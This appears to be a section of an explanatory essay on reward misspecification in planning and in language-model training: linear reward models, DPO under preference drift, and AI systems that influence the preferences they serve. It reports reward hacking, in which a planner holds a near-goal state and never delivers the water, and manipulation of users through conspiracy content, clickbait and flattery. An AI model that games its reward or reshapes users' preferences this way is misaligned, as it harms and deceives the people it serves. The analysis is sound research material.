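A planner can also fail because the reward includes points for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy reward also includes a small amount for being one step away from the goal, the agent can earn the highest average reward by staying there. At the dam, suppose delivering water in July is worth 20, and an analyst wrongly adds 0.1 for every day the lake is full. An operator who keeps the lake full for 60 days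 and then delivers the water scores 26, while a planner that keeps it full all year scores 36.5 and never delivers any water.

### Linearity and constancy in language-model rewards

Chatbot developers call the reward they fit to people's comparisons a reward model. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical design as a single layer on top of a language model's last layer. In the linear version that the paper analyses, the score is θ·φ(x,a), where x is the prompt, a is the response and φ contains features the network has learned. The score can still depend on the words in complicated ways, because φ does. But if the developer keeps the network fixed and fits only θ, the reward is an ordinary linear reward on given features and can have the same faults.

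Linearity is more restrictive when a developer adds up separate scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 2, three extra points of helpfulness outweigh the loss of one point of safety, whatever the user asks. Son and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how best to rob a store, where rewarding helpfulness can produce an unsafe response. Fixed weights on the two scores also can't fully represent a threshold preference, such as wanting every response to reach a minimum level of safety before helpfulness counts.

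The usual training methods also assume a constant reward. The Bradley-Terry model has no date in it, so an old comparison counts as evidence about the same reward as a new one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it makes the same assumption. It treats

r(x,a) = τ log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)]

as the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the chatbot being trained, π₀ is the chatbot before training, and τ controls how far the two can differ. If people have changed their minds, the date becomes hidden context, and their old answers look like random mistakes.

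### Preference drift in training data

Son and colleagues adapt DPO by letting the reward depend on the date and giving less weight to older comparisons. If T is the present and a comparison dates from time t, they multiply its log-likelihood by

ρ^(T−t−1),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.95, a comparison counts about half as much as one made 14 steps later. Suppose preferences reverse at step 81 of 100, with the same number of comparisons at each step. Only 20% of the data reflect the new preferences, so ordinary DPO learns the old ones. The weighting raises the new preferences' share to about 65%.

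The drawback is that the method makes less use of the old data. For linear features and a known limit on the total drift, the researchers prove that the expected loss shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. They compare this with n^(−1/2) for standard methods that assume a constant reward. By these rates, halving the loss takes 16 times as much data instead of 4.

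They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, using simulated drift, and measured how often its ranking of two new responses matched current preferences. In one test, answers to questions about global issues shifted gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The weighted method was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored dates. In other tests, the preferences switched abruptly from one automated judge to another. The weighted method's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and reversed most of the comparisons. When preferences did not change, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

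Including the date in the prompt, which corresponds to adding time to the state, did not meaningfully help in the opinion test. The model had to answer for a date later than any in its training data, so it would have had to extrapolate the trend.

These results show that the method can follow drift, but not how much real preferences drift. In one set of tests, the researchers also chose ρ using the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. Discounting old data assumes that the most recent preferences are the best guide to current ones. If preferences are seasonal, like a dam operator's, data from last July may be a better guide to this July than data from last month. If a company starts asking a different group of people, the answers can change even though nobody's preferences have.

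A developer can sometimes keep the weights out of the trained model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares training a predictor on weighted errors with training it to estimate probabilities and applying the weights afterwards. Suppose opening the dam's gates unnecessarily causes a loss of 1 and failing to open them before a flood causes a loss of 9. The operator should open them when the probability of a flood is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the loss from a missed flood falls to 3, the threshold becomes 25%. An operator with a probability forecast only has to change the threshold. A predictor trained on the old losses may have learned to treat days with probabilities of 15% and 40% alike, and no new threshold can then separate them.

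Gans proves that separate training is at least as good for every decision of this kind if building in the weights makes extra information less valuable to the training process. Some weightings do not meet this condition. Building in the preferences can also be better when people find it hard to turn probabilities into good decisions. For language models, his analysis implies that training on human feedback improves responses if the objective is correct and stable, but makes the model less adaptable if the objective changes.

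### Which preferences should an assistant serve?

Even with a perfect record of someone's changing preferences, an assistant would still need a way to choose which of them to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Including Alice's state of mind in the model's state would make the reward a fixed function, but it would not settle whether her earlier or later preferences should take priority.

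The assistant can also influence the preferences it serves. In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one 100. Ten steps of conspiracy theories total 800 if each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, and −1,000 if every step is scored by his original preferences.

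Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | Favours making the person easier to please |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
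| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each step, which the system must not influence | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | Those at each step, with no planning ahead | Can still favour harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One chosen set, such as the person's considered preferences | Someone has to decide which set is right |
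| Unambiguous improvement | All the preferences the person could come to have | Inaction may be the only option they all accept |

They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time come closest to the real-time objective, and that training chatbots on human feedback, as is usually done, resembles the final objective. A person who rates a response after reading it may already have been swayed by its flattery or confident tone.

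Planning further ahead can give a system more incentive to influence a person's preferences. In a simple setting with two sets of preferences and a permanent switch between them, Carroll and colleagues prove that a real-time system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch if the person's long-run average rating would be higher after it. Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem, because such a system has no reason to avoid clickbait, which earns a high rating immediately but loses the user's trust later.

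### Constant weights as a safeguard

A developer can require a system to use constant weights even when people's own weights change. If the developer fixes the reward before the system starts to act, the system cannot raise its score by changing the preferences that determine that score. This rule would stop the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it would let Alice bind her later self, as the resolute person does in the gym example.

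Carroll and colleagues reply that the starting preferences may be bad. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will try to convert him back if he changes his mind. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial preferences may encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would later have questioned. Measuring the preferences again periodically may not help, because by then the system may have influenced the person to repeat them.

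A fixed reward does not remove every reason to influence people either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial preferences will persuade him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and will then keep encouraging him although he is miserable. The change in his preferences is a side effect of pursuing what he first wanted, and earns the system no reward in itself.

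Constant weights therefore protect people from a system that would change their preferences to make them easier to satisfy, but they also ignore changes people make for good reasons. This matters little for a brief task, but it matters a lot for an assistant that someone uses for years, and in education and therapy, where changing how a person thinks may be the purpose. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective suits every case, but note that people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.
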